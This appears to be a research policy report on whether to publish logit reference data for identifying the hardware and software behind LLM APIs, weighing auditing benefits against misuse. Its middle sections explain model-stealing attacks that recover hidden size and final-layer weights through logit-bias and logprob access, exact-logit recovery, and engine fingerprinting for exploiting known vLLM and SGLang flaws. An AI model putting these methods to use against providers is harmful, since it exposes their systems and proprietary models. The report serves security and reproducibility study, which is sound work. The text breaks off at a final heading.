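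To compare the methods, they made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, some changed by as little as one extra training step. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy is, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
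| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, even though they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

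Like the border-input monitoring in the previous section, this method does not show what caused a change. Labelled logits would help most here. If an endpoint's logprobs changed from the pattern of an A100 to that of an L40S, a tester with reference data for both would have a likely explanation. This would work only for endpoints that return logprobs, which were 164 of the 710 that the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter. The researchers released their code, including the program that generates the altered models, and a file listing the exact version of every Python dependency. Wimbauer and colleagues cite the group's findings on silent changes, but their own experiments used new data.

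Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has the clearest record of other people reusing its data. Moonshot publishes the models' parameters, and other companies sell access to the models. After complaints about tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have other software do something, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends each vendor 4,000 requests and checks whether the vendor's model calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's own service and whether the calls are in a valid format.

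The results from Moonshot's own service vary between runs, so the company ran it several times to set a tolerance. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, these runs averaged 84 percent on the measure of agreement, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80 percent. In November 2025, Groq scored 69.5 percent and Nebius 50.6 percent. But every call from Groq had a valid format, compared with only 72 percent of calls from Together, which passed on agreement.

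These failures need not mean that a vendor cheated. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI blames wrong sampling settings for many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. It released a wider set of tests with Kimi K2.6, and a full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Few customers would pay for that, which is a reason to share results as well as code.

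Moonshot published half of its original 4,000 requests, along with its own service's responses. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* repackages this data for users of that evaluation toolkit, and *Agent Vendor Verifier* builds on Moonshot's project by adding measures of speed and reliability. In both cases, outsiders used an existing baseline instead of building their own.

The three audits show that services often differ from what customers expect and that people reuse published tests. None of the audits identified a GPU, however, so they do not show that customers would use a hardware test in the same way.

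### When a repetition fails

The scientific argument applies even if no customer ever runs a test. A second group may fail to reproduce a result only because it used a different platform. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to their source code for the software versions, so the paper alone does not specify the platforms. *BlockLock* (2026), which concerns making language models give repeatable outputs, lists versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers, CUDA and cuDNN in the paper itself, and names the arithmetic and attention settings that the researchers turned off.

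Even a complete list may not be enough, because some software adjusts its settings to the machine. By default, the engine SGLang sets the size of the pieces in which it processes a prompt according to the GPU's memory. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) therefore warns that repeating its comparison of engines on a different GPU means comparing a different pair of configurations. The paper's documentation also identifies the software images by a digest, a code computed from their contents, because a publisher can later attach the same version tag to different software.

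If a replication fails, the original logits can help a second group narrow down the cause. After rerunning the published analysis, the group can send the same prompts to its own copy of a platform and compare the logits. If they are identical, the platforms match for those prompts, and the fault probably lies in the classifier. If they differ, something about the platform has changed or was missing from the description. The group can also run the original classifier on its new logits to find out whether the classifier had learned to recognize a GPU type or only a quirk of the machines in the first experiment. Without the original logits, the group could see that the classifier does not work but could not tell these problems apart.

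The scarcity of GPUs, a common complaint, is a weaker argument for publishing because testers can rent them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each platform requires about 60,000 tokens of data, which would cost $3 at their upper price of $0.05 per thousand. Renting and setting up the machines costs more than that, and the group could not use every GPU in every test in its own image experiments, partly because the servers were in different places. But money is probably less of an obstacle than recreating an old software setup exactly.

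Outputs from commercial platforms can become impossible to collect again. Gao and colleagues were still gathering data when Anyscale shut down its public endpoints in August 2024, and they had answers from only one of its models on one set of prompts. Those saved answers are now the only way to check what the paper reports about Anyscale.

Machine-learning security has a poor record of sharing data and code. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023) surveyed nearly 750 papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 and found no statistically significant difference in the availability of artifacts before and after the conferences set up committees to evaluate them. But the artifacts that passed an evaluation worked more often than the others.

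More recent evidence suggests that some papers may have tested the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a group unconnected with the hardware paper, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. In papers from two 2024 conferences, the group found 92 projects that used language models through a commercial interface, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code repositories for these services' web addresses and identified 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them.

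The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test that checks which model is answering, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. They also do not extend these results to the other 14 services. Four of the 17 services have closed. If a research team used one of those four for a paper and did not keep the outputs, nobody can now establish which model produced them.

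This is a good argument for publishing outputs in general. It applies less strongly to platform identification, because the most important data there come from open-weight models on known machines, and another group can at least try to regenerate them.

### Fingerprints for regulators

Governments that restrict the sale of advanced chips may want to know where the chips end up. One proposal is to have a trusted server send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance, and several servers together can narrow down the location. But the owner could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer. Nvidia's chips can prove their identity with secret keys stored on them, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that someone with physical access might be able to extract the keys.

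One proposal is to identify each chip by its manufacturing variations. A program makes the many processing units of a GPU compete to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The server sends a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so the owner cannot simply replay an old response. A regulator would record the chip's responses to many seeds before the sale and ask for some of them again afterwards.

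On 24 rented H200 GPUs, Tee and Happel matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent. They used only two seeds in this test, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive years of use, transport or changes in temperature. Timing is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who ran the program one percent faster would gain about 29 milliseconds, enough for light to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back.

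Tee and Happel published their full code and data. Their paper includes only a simplified version of the program, and they warn that the omitted details are essential to its accuracy, so readers need the repository to check the result. However, they also recommend developing many different fingerprinting programs, partly because an owner who had defeated every known program would still fear unknown ones. That advice only works if a regulator keeps some of its programs secret.

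In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to find out how busy a GPU is by sending it computations, such as large matrix multiplications, and timing the answers. A slow answer suggests that the chip is also working on something else. The tests do not rely on the chip's own usage counters, which its operator could forge. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, not proof.

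Both projects need the chip's operator to run a special program. Platform identification needs only a model's outputs, so a regulator could try it on a public service whose operator refuses to cooperate. It would reveal at most the type of chip, not the individual chip, and it would not work on a service that runs a secret model. Labelled logits from Zhang's group would therefore give regulators a modest extra tool but would not help with the location problem.

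### Why not leave it to an auditor?

An independent auditor could rent the GPUs, collect its own reference data and keep it private. Customers would still learn whether a provider was honest, but attackers would not get the data. Secrecy would also make cheating harder. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could learn to recognize their monitoring requests and answer those consistently while changing how it answers all others, although they think being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

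Reference data can be wrong or misleading, and the provider under test is often best placed to find the mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case, in which a contributor to the inference engine ran Moonshot's published test on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Taken at face value, the result meant that vLLM ran the model badly.

The contributor traced the gap to three faults, partly in Moonshot's own files. The template that prepares a conversation for the model did not explicitly declare a setting that tells the model to begin its reply, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons. The template also garbled some empty messages that vLLM had converted to another form. The third fault was in vLLM, which rejected tool calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format. Moonshot corrected its template, and the number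 of successful calls rose to 1,007.

The investigation also showed that Moonshot's service did more than run the published model. It renamed irregular identifiers before passing them to the model, and it had a component that prevented the model from calling tools not listed in the request. vLLM had no such component, and more than 300 calls still failed the format check. A vendor that scored badly might therefore have been running the same model that Moonshot had published. If the requests and the official responses had been private, the vendor would have had only its score to work from when disputing the result.

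Gao and colleagues found that the token counts providers reported did not fit the standard Llama 3.1 template, which inserts the current date into each prompt. They switched to the older Llama 3 template, which did fit. Had they kept the standard one, they might have flagged honest providers, and a provider would have needed to see the reference prompts to prove the mistake. The equivalent mistake in platform identification would be a wrong batch size or attention backend in the reference data, which could make an honest provider's H100 look like some other chip.

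Auditors can still keep an audit secret until it is over. Gao and colleagues told no provider about their work before publishing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during the study, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Both groups later released their code, and Gao's group also released the answers.

But the vLLM contributor did not need everything Moonshot had. Half of the requests are still private, and Moonshot does not explain why in its description of the test. This split lets a vendor investigate a bad score using the public half, while Moonshot can use the private half to check that the vendor has fixed the service and not merely tuned it to the test.

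## The case for holding the data and code back

An attacker could use the reference data just as easily as the customers, auditors and other researchers assumed in the case for release. One worry is reconnaissance, in which an attacker works out what software a service runs before trying to break into it. A separate worry is that logits carry information about the model as well as the platform, and some companies keep their models secret.

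### Reconnaissance

Wimbauer and colleagues argue that attackers could use their method for reconnaissance. They call identifying the engine and the other components "the first step toward a security breach", because the attacker can then look up that engine's published flaws.

They cite three flaws from the first months of 2026, all listed in the CVE Program's international catalogue of software flaws. Each can let an outsider run code on the server. *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM servers that accept images. CVE-2026-27893 (2026) describes one through which vLLM could run code from a malicious model even when the operator had forbidden it. The SGLang entry, *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), also involves a malicious model file. In the table, severity runs from 0 to 10, and the last two columns give the judgement of the US cybersecurity agency CISA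 within a day of publication.

| Flaw | Engine | Published | Severity | What it requires | Could attackers automate it? | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM | 2 February | 9.8 | A server that accepts images | Yes | None known |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 26 March | 8.8 | An operator who loads a malicious model | No | None known |
| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | 20 April | 9.8 | An operator who loads a malicious model file | Yes | Demonstration code public |

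The severity scores are high, but only the first flaw fits the reconnaissance argument well. Someone typing questions into a chatbot cannot make its operator load a malicious model, whatever they know about the engine. They would have to publish such a model and hope that an operator used it. Knowing who runs SGLang would at most help them decide whom to persuade. Severity scores also measure how much damage a flaw could do, not how likely it is to be exploited. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, a standard forecasting system gave the SGLang flaw about a 1.1 percent chance of exploitation as of 13 October, though that was higher than the figure for about two thirds of catalogued flaws.

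Identifying the engine also doesn't reveal its version. vLLM fixed the image flaw in version 0.14.1 and the other one in 0.18.0. All of Wimbauer's vLLM reference systems ran version 0.15.0, so the classifiers learned to recognize vLLM but not to tell a vulnerable release from a fixed one. Training on more versions might not help, because a fix to the way a server handles a bad image need not change the model's arithmetic. If it doesn't, the releases before and after the fix would belong to the same equivalence class.

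An attacker can also skip identification and try every known flaw in turn. This would probably take little effort, since CISA judged that attackers could automate two of the three. But failed attacks tend to leave traces in a server's logs, while the ten or so prompts needed to identify an engine at temperature 0 look harmless. Fingerprinting would therefore be of some use to a careful attacker with a few valuable targets, but of very little use to one who scans thousands of servers.

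If the operator has already installed the fixes, knowing that the server runs vLLM mainly tells an attacker which attacks will fail. Secrecy helps most in the period between a flaw becoming public and the operator fixing it, which can last weeks. Red Hat, which sells packaged versions of vLLM, wrote in the record for the image flaw that it had no workaround that met its standards. The version numbers of the first unaffected builds of its AI Inference Server 3.2 appear to be timestamps from 27 February, 25 days after the flaw became public.

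An attacker who had already catalogued services by engine could make good use of those weeks. The catalogue would also stay useful, because new flaws keep appearing. *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an SGLang flaw published in July that can expose a model's weights on servers that require no access key. *CVE-2026-41523*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another vLLM flaw, which was fixed in version 0.22.0.

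Unlike these flaws, fingerprinting cannot be patched. Wimbauer and colleagues think it unrealistic for every provider to adopt the same hardware and software. A provider can add noise, but hiding the platform takes enough noise to change some answers. It can also limit the number and length of the prompts each customer sends, but an attacker can spread the prompts over many accounts. The researchers admit that they cannot entirely prevent misuse. The discoverers of an ordinary flaw can wait for a fix and then publish everything. Fingerprinting has no fix to wait for, so a reference collection stays useful to attackers for as long as operators keep running the platforms in it. This is a good reason to treat the data more cautiously than the description of the method. Wimbauer's group linked to no data or code, but did not give security as a reason.

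Withholding the data would protect operators who serve open-weight models on open-source engines and are slow to install fixes. The largest AI companies are not in this group because outsiders cannot build reference systems for their proprietary software. An attacker has to know both the model and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation, but attackers can often extract these instructions. The classifiers were still right about 99.7 percent of the time with system prompts written for particular applications.

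The argument also applies much more to some data than to other data. Wimbauer's labelled text responses identify engines. The logits that Zhang and colleagues promised have labels for GPU types, number formats and attention kernels, and no classifier in their language-model tests described earlier had to choose between engines. These logits would probably be of little help to an attacker looking for vLLM servers.

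### How logits reveal a model's size

Each logit depends on the model and the prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences that reveal the platform. A large enough collection of logits also reveals part of the model's design.

Just before a language model computes its logits, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden size, $d$. The last layer turns the hidden state $h$ into logits by multiplying it by a fixed table of weights, $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

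$$z = Wh$$

A model's vocabulary is usually far larger than its hidden size. A model might have 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, in which case all 100,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers and cannot all vary independently.

The effect appears in a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2, where token A's logit is the first number in the hidden state, B's is the second, C's is their sum, and D's is twice the first minus the second.

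| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out the hidden size. The third row is twice the first row minus the second. For D, that is 2 × 5 − 0, or 10. Every later prompt will also give some mixture of the first two rows, so the hidden size must be 2. The outsider can also see that C is always A plus B, which reveals part of the last layer's content.

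The same method works on logprobs if the outsider first subtracts each row's average, which removes the constant that separates them from logits. Rounding is harder to handle because it prevents a row from a real model from being an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction, when only rounding noise remains.

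*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open-weight models. For five of them, the position of the drop gave the hidden size to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method returned 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Taking a layer from a commercial model

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. Customers could also add a bias of their choice to the logits of particular tokens, for example to discourage a word. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push other tokens into the top five, then subtracted it from the result. By doing this for a few tokens at a time, they reconstructed all the logits relative to one reference token.

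OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also extracted the last layer, which closely matched the real weights except for one unavoidable ambiguity. In the toy example, an outsider can learn that C is A plus B, but not which two numbers the model uses internally to produce A, B and C. This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed commercial model. But the layer was one of many, and the researchers saw no obvious way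 to extract the next one and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* is a precedent for publishing a method while destroying the logits collected with it. The paper describes the method in full, but the researchers deleted all the data from the attack. They published the sizes of three models that OpenAI had retired and, at OpenAI's request, withheld those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. To protect the weights, they did not extract the final layer of the three models whose extraction costs are estimates. Before publishing, they told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that might be vulnerable to a variant. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

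Another team published a guess at one of the withheld numbers in March 2024, the same month as Carlini's paper. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had found the same weakness independently. In February they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true size was 4,096, partly because designers usually choose powers of two and partly because corrupted outputs can only push the estimate up.

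OpenAI's service complicated the work of Finlayson and colleagues by returning one of several slightly different outputs for the same request. They suggest that copies of the model on different hardware could explain this. They told the outputs apart by the gap between the two highest logprobs, a crude form of fingerprinting, but did not try to identify the hardware.

The researchers disagreed with treating any of this as a threat, because they thought a competitor gains nothing useful from a model's hidden size, while customers gain a way to check for unannounced changes to the model. But their paper also gives a good reason not to publish a closed model's logits. Once someone has collected enough full lists of logits to span the model's output space, anyone can use them to fill in the missing logits of a new output. For a service like gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers estimate that this reduces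 the number of requests needed for one full list from 20,000 to 800, and they note that the starting collection could be "made public and reused". Publishing it would spare every later attacker the largest part of the expense.

The risk also depends on the form of the data. To find a hidden size of 4,096 by this method, an attacker needs logits for the same set of more than 4,096 tokens on every prompt. The fingerprinting method of Zhang and colleagues keeps only the 256 highest logits at each step, and the tokens vary from step to step. Such data would be much harder to use in this way, even if it came from a closed model.

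### Extraction with less access

Many providers have since stopped returning several logprobs or accepting a bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much still leaks when a service returns only the logprob of the token it chose. The paper's method, NightVision, sends unusual prompts that make many different next tokens plausible, and samples each prompt repeatedly. It keeps only the tokens that appear under every prompt in a large group, which yields a complete table like the one above, but noisier. It then estimates the number of layers and parameters from how long the model takes to respond to prompts of different lengths.

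The method's estimates of hidden size were off by an average of 23 percent across 32 open-weight models. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. For models with at least three billion parameters, the errors in the number of layers and parameters averaged about 53 percent. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Where the two could be compared, the method cost 12 to 190 times as much as one of Carlini's attacks. Ellis and colleagues did not test it on a commercial service.

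NightVision also connects the two worries about release. Its timing component works best when the attacker has calibrated it on a similar system, because response times depend on the GPU, the number format and the attention routine. An attacker who had already identified the platform could presumably choose a better system to calibrate on.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, need even less access, because their method uses no logprobs. Earlier methods could recover only the gaps between logits, because the constant that separates logprobs from logits cancels out. Chen and Gong found that when a server adds a customer's bias to a logit, the rounding of the sum depends on the size of the logit. This rounding occasionally changes which token the server selects, and with suitable biases those changes reveal the missing constant. On a small Qwen model,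 they recovered exact logits for all 128 test inputs on each of three engines (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), using about 120 requests per input.

The researchers ran these tests on their own machines under fixed conditions, and the method fails if a service does not accept a bias. In a separate test with two other small models, changing the batch size changed 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits, because it changed the logits themselves. As a simple defence, they propose subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias. Their paper appeared while they were still preparing to notify the maintainers of the three engines.

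*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) treats the same kind of leak as useful. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The rescaled states lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches and rotates into an ellipse in many dimensions, and every model has its own ellipse. A complete list of logprobs that lies on a particular model's ellipse almost certainly came from that model, so a trusted third party who had the ellipse could settle a dispute over whether a company's model had produced a harmful answer.

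This only works if outsiders cannot find the ellipse. Determining an ellipse takes five points in two dimensions and $d(d+3)/2$ points in $d$ dimensions, which is about 8.4 million for a hidden size of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They estimate that fitting the ellipse would then take four years of computing for babbage-002 and thousands of years for the largest model, but warn that these extrapolations are rough.

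A public collection of a closed model's complete outputs would reduce the first cost but not the second. But it could also help with a simpler kind of forgery. The researchers point out that someone could splice saved genuine outputs into a sequence the model never produced, and each piece would pass the test. They suggest checking suspicious sequences against a database of everything the provider has produced, or testing whether the pieces fit together.

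### Training a rival model

A competitor that can copy what a model does may not care about the model's hidden size or last layer. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that this is a standard way to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller and cheaper one. Distilling another company's model without its agreement is a way of copying its product.

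Text and logits give the student different amounts of information. With text, the student sees only the token $t$ that the teacher chose, and training reduces the first quantity below. With logits, the student sees the probability $p_i$ that the teacher gave to every token, and training reduces the second:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q_t \qquad\qquad L_{\text{logits}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the student assigns to token $i$. If the teacher samples its tokens from $p$, the first quantity equals the second on average. Text therefore gives the student the same training signal on average, but with a lot of noise.

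The three-token example from the start of the report shows how much more information logits give than text. The teacher's probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A single logit list gives all three. A single token of text will usually be the first one, and gives almost no information about the other two. To estimate the 0.24 to within about 0.01 from text alone, a developer would need roughly 1,800 answers to the same prompt. A token with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in text, but it has a logit like any other. In practice the difference is smaller than in this example, because a student trains on many prompts and much of the noise averages out.

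Finlayson and colleagues (2024) mention distillation as one use of full outputs, and suspect that services withhold them partly to prevent abuse and partly because of their size. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting a layer adds anything to the threat that distillation already poses. A distilled copy need only match the original's performance on some set of tasks, whereas Carlini and colleagues were trying to recover the actual weights.

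Data collected for platform identification would be poor training data for distillation, even if it came from a closed model. The method of Zhang and colleagues collects only about 4,000 random words per platform, and a student model trained on these would learn how the teacher continues lists of random words. Distillation is therefore a weak reason for researchers to withhold such a dataset, though it is a serious reason for a company not to sell access to its full logits.

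### Open-weight and closed models

Extraction and distillation are no reason to withhold logits from an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, read the hidden size from a settings file, inspect the last layer and generate as many logits as they like. Logits depend on the weights, the prompt and the platform. If the weights and prompt are public, the logits can reveal only the platform, which a reference collection already labels. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own GPUs and publish the results therefore disclose no secrets about the model. The collection can do harm only when someone compares it with another system's outputs, so the remaining risk is reconnaissance.

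Closed models call for more caution, and research since 2024 has strengthened the case for it. Carlini and Finlayson needed a bias setting to reconstruct the full list of logits. Two years later, NightVision could estimate a model's size without one, using a single logprob at each step. A researcher who had published a large collection of a closed model's logits in 2023, believing it harmless, could not have withdrawn it when the extraction papers appeared. Open-weight models do not carry this risk because their weights are already public.

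Some companies fall between these cases because they serve an open-weight model with private changes. They may have trained it further on their own data, or added a system prompt they regard as a trade secret. Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2024 that full outputs can help show which kind of change a company has made. If the logits change but still lie in the same space, the company has probably changed its hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the company has altered the last layer too.

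Logits can also reveal what was in the prompt. Finlayson's 2026 paper cites methods that reconstruct a prompt from the logprobs that follow it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a small classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could use just the top 20 logits to detect, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the question had not asked about. Those details could come from the provider's hidden instructions if the logits are from a commercial service, but they come from the researcher's own prompts if the model ran on the researcher's machine.

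## The case for release with conditions

The arguments about misuse apply much more strongly to some parts of a platform-identification release than to others. The case for conditional release rests on this difference. Researchers publish by default and have to argue for each exception separately.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes open science as separate commitments to open papers, open data, open code and pre-registration (publishing the analysis plan in advance). A team that studies a company's internal records may be able to publish its code but not the records.

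### How the rules developed

Some of the main computer-security conferences have written this position into their rules. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), the computing association USENIX introduced an open-science policy for the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, one of the field's four leading conferences. Researchers had to share the data and code behind accepted papers by default and justify any omission in detail. Acceptable reasons included licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns, such as those raised by zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. USENIX warned that researchers who promised artifacts but did not deliver them risked a ban from future editions.

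For 2026, USENIX made the artifact deadline earlier so that reviewers could examine the artifacts before deciding on the paper. It also stated that if reviewers disagreed with the authors' justification for not sharing an artifact, the authors had to submit it or have the paper rejected.

An exception for one item does not cover the rest, so a team with a proprietary dataset must still publish its source code. USENIX recommends a restricted-access repository for sensitive items and a public one for everything else. It will rescind a paper's acceptance if its authors restrict access to any non-sensitive item, even if they do so after the evaluation.

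The rules for 2027 are looser in some respects. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing an artifact, though authors should still show such items to the reviewers if at all possible. The ethics appendix, compulsory in 2026, is now only recommended, because the organizers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis. They have also stopped accepting replication papers, which they had invited the year before, so someone who failed to replicate a platform-identification study would have one fewer place to publish the result.

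ACM CCS, another of the four leading conferences, has a similar policy. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* accepts the risk of releasing adversarial methods prematurely as a reason for withholding an artifact. It also encourages authors to offer partial, synthetic or redacted versions, and reviewers may count an unconvincing reason against the paper.

| Conference | When artifacts are due | Accepted reason closest to misuse | Discussion of ethics |
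|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025 | After acceptance | Ethical concerns, such as zero-day exploits | Required |
| USENIX Security 2026 | With the paper | Attackers could use the method before defences are in place | Required |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Within three days of the paper | "Adversarial risk" | Recommended |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Within three days of the paper | Premature release of adversarial methods | Required if the paper raises concerns |

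Both 2026 policies are worded as if a defence is coming and authors need to wait for it. Wimbauer and colleagues think that nobody can remove the fingerprinting signal in practice, so a reviewer could conclude either that the risk never ends and the authors may withhold the data forever, or that waiting would achieve nothing and the exception does not apply. The 2027 wording avoids this problem because it has no time limit, but it also gives reviewers less basis for testing an excuse.

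Authors who dislike these policies can submit elsewhere. Of the other two leading security conferences, IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" sharing for 2026, and NDSS made artifact submission optional. In its 2027 *Call for Papers*, AsiaCCS asks authors who do not provide artifacts to state that they have valid reasons.

Zhang and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, so the security conferences' rules didn't apply to them. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics* for 2025, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but they need not cover every risk from speculative or unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose method. Platform identification is not a general-purpose method, and Zhang and colleagues discuss strategies against its use, so some unwelcome uses were evidently foreseeable in 2025. The risk of attackers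 looking up an engine's known flaws was perhaps less obvious then, but Wimbauer and colleagues have since described it in print, so a team submitting similar work today could hardly call it speculative.

The effect of the security conferences' policies on what authors share is unclear. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, a statistical comparison of artifact evaluation in the two fields, credits mandates such as USENIX's with more than doubling participation in a single year. But Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, searched nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading conferences for links to artifacts and found that sharing did not consistently increase when policies changed in recent years. The two findings are compatible because USENIX made an availability check compulsory, so authors who would have posted a link anyway now count as participants.

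The policy changes coincided with a clear shift towards stable hosting services. USENIX no longer accepts GitHub as a permanent archive, according to USENIX Security's *Badges* page. The owner of a GitHub repository can change or delete it at any time. USENIX recommends Zenodo, a public research archive, and also accepts similar repositories such as Figshare and Software Heritage. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper links to GitHub, which would not satisfy USENIX on its own.

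Links that authors set up for anonymous review are even less durable. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) checked 104 papers on using language models to validate software vulnerabilities and found a publicly reachable artifact for 59. Two other repositories worked at the first check but had expired by the time the researchers tried to download them.

### Ways of limiting a release

With restricted access, the files are in a permanent archive where anyone can see that they exist, but readers have to request a copy. On Zenodo, the authors decide who gets one. They are experts on the data, but they also have the most to lose if someone finds a mistake in it. USENIX sets no criteria for granting requests and no deadline for answering them. Independent auditors, small companies and hobbyists are the most likely to miss out, since they may have no university email address to support their requests.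 The arrangement fails if the authors stop answering requests, or if one approved reader passes the files on, because nobody can recall a copy.

An embargo, which authors request, holds back the whole paper until a date set by the conference. At USENIX Security 2026, papers from the first review cycle would normally appear soon after the final deadline of 15 January, but USENIX released embargoed papers on 12 August, nearly seven months later. Until then, only the reviewers and anyone the authors choose to tell can act on the findings, so most defenders must wait too. The date follows the conference's schedule, regardless of how long a defence takes. An embargo achieves little once the authors have posted a preprint, as Zhang and colleagues did months before their conference.

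Delayed release lets the authors publish the paper immediately and the data later. Readers cannot rerun the analysis in the meantime, and the authors may forget or abandon the data release. It is still unclear, for example, whether Zhang and colleagues released the logit dataset they promised. An archive that opens the files automatically on a fixed date would prevent a forgotten or abandoned release.

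Delaying release could make more sense for reference data than for most security research. The data becomes less useful against live services as operators replace their GPUs and engines, but readers can still use it years later to check the published accuracy. How quickly it becomes less useful is unknown. Wimbauer's group tested only one version of each engine, so its results do not show whether an engine's fingerprint persists after an update.

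Redacted and synthetic data work poorly here because authors decide what to remove or imitate, and readers who need the missing details can't get them. Rounding the logits to a few decimal places would make them less useful to an attacker, but it could also erase the small differences that the study is about. A program that generated plausible synthetic logits would leave rounding errors from its own arithmetic, not from the GPU named on the label. Readers could use such data to check that the analysis code runs, but not to confirm that an A100 and an H100 differ.

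Authors can also let reviewers examine the data in confidence. At USENIX, at least two committee members evaluate each artifact, and they may not keep any part of it. Authors who cannot publish an item can still ask the committee to check whether it works and reproduces the paper's results. This gives readers some assurance without giving them the data. However, only the availability check is required, so a paper can appear even if no one on the committee has rerun its analysis.

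### Whom to notify

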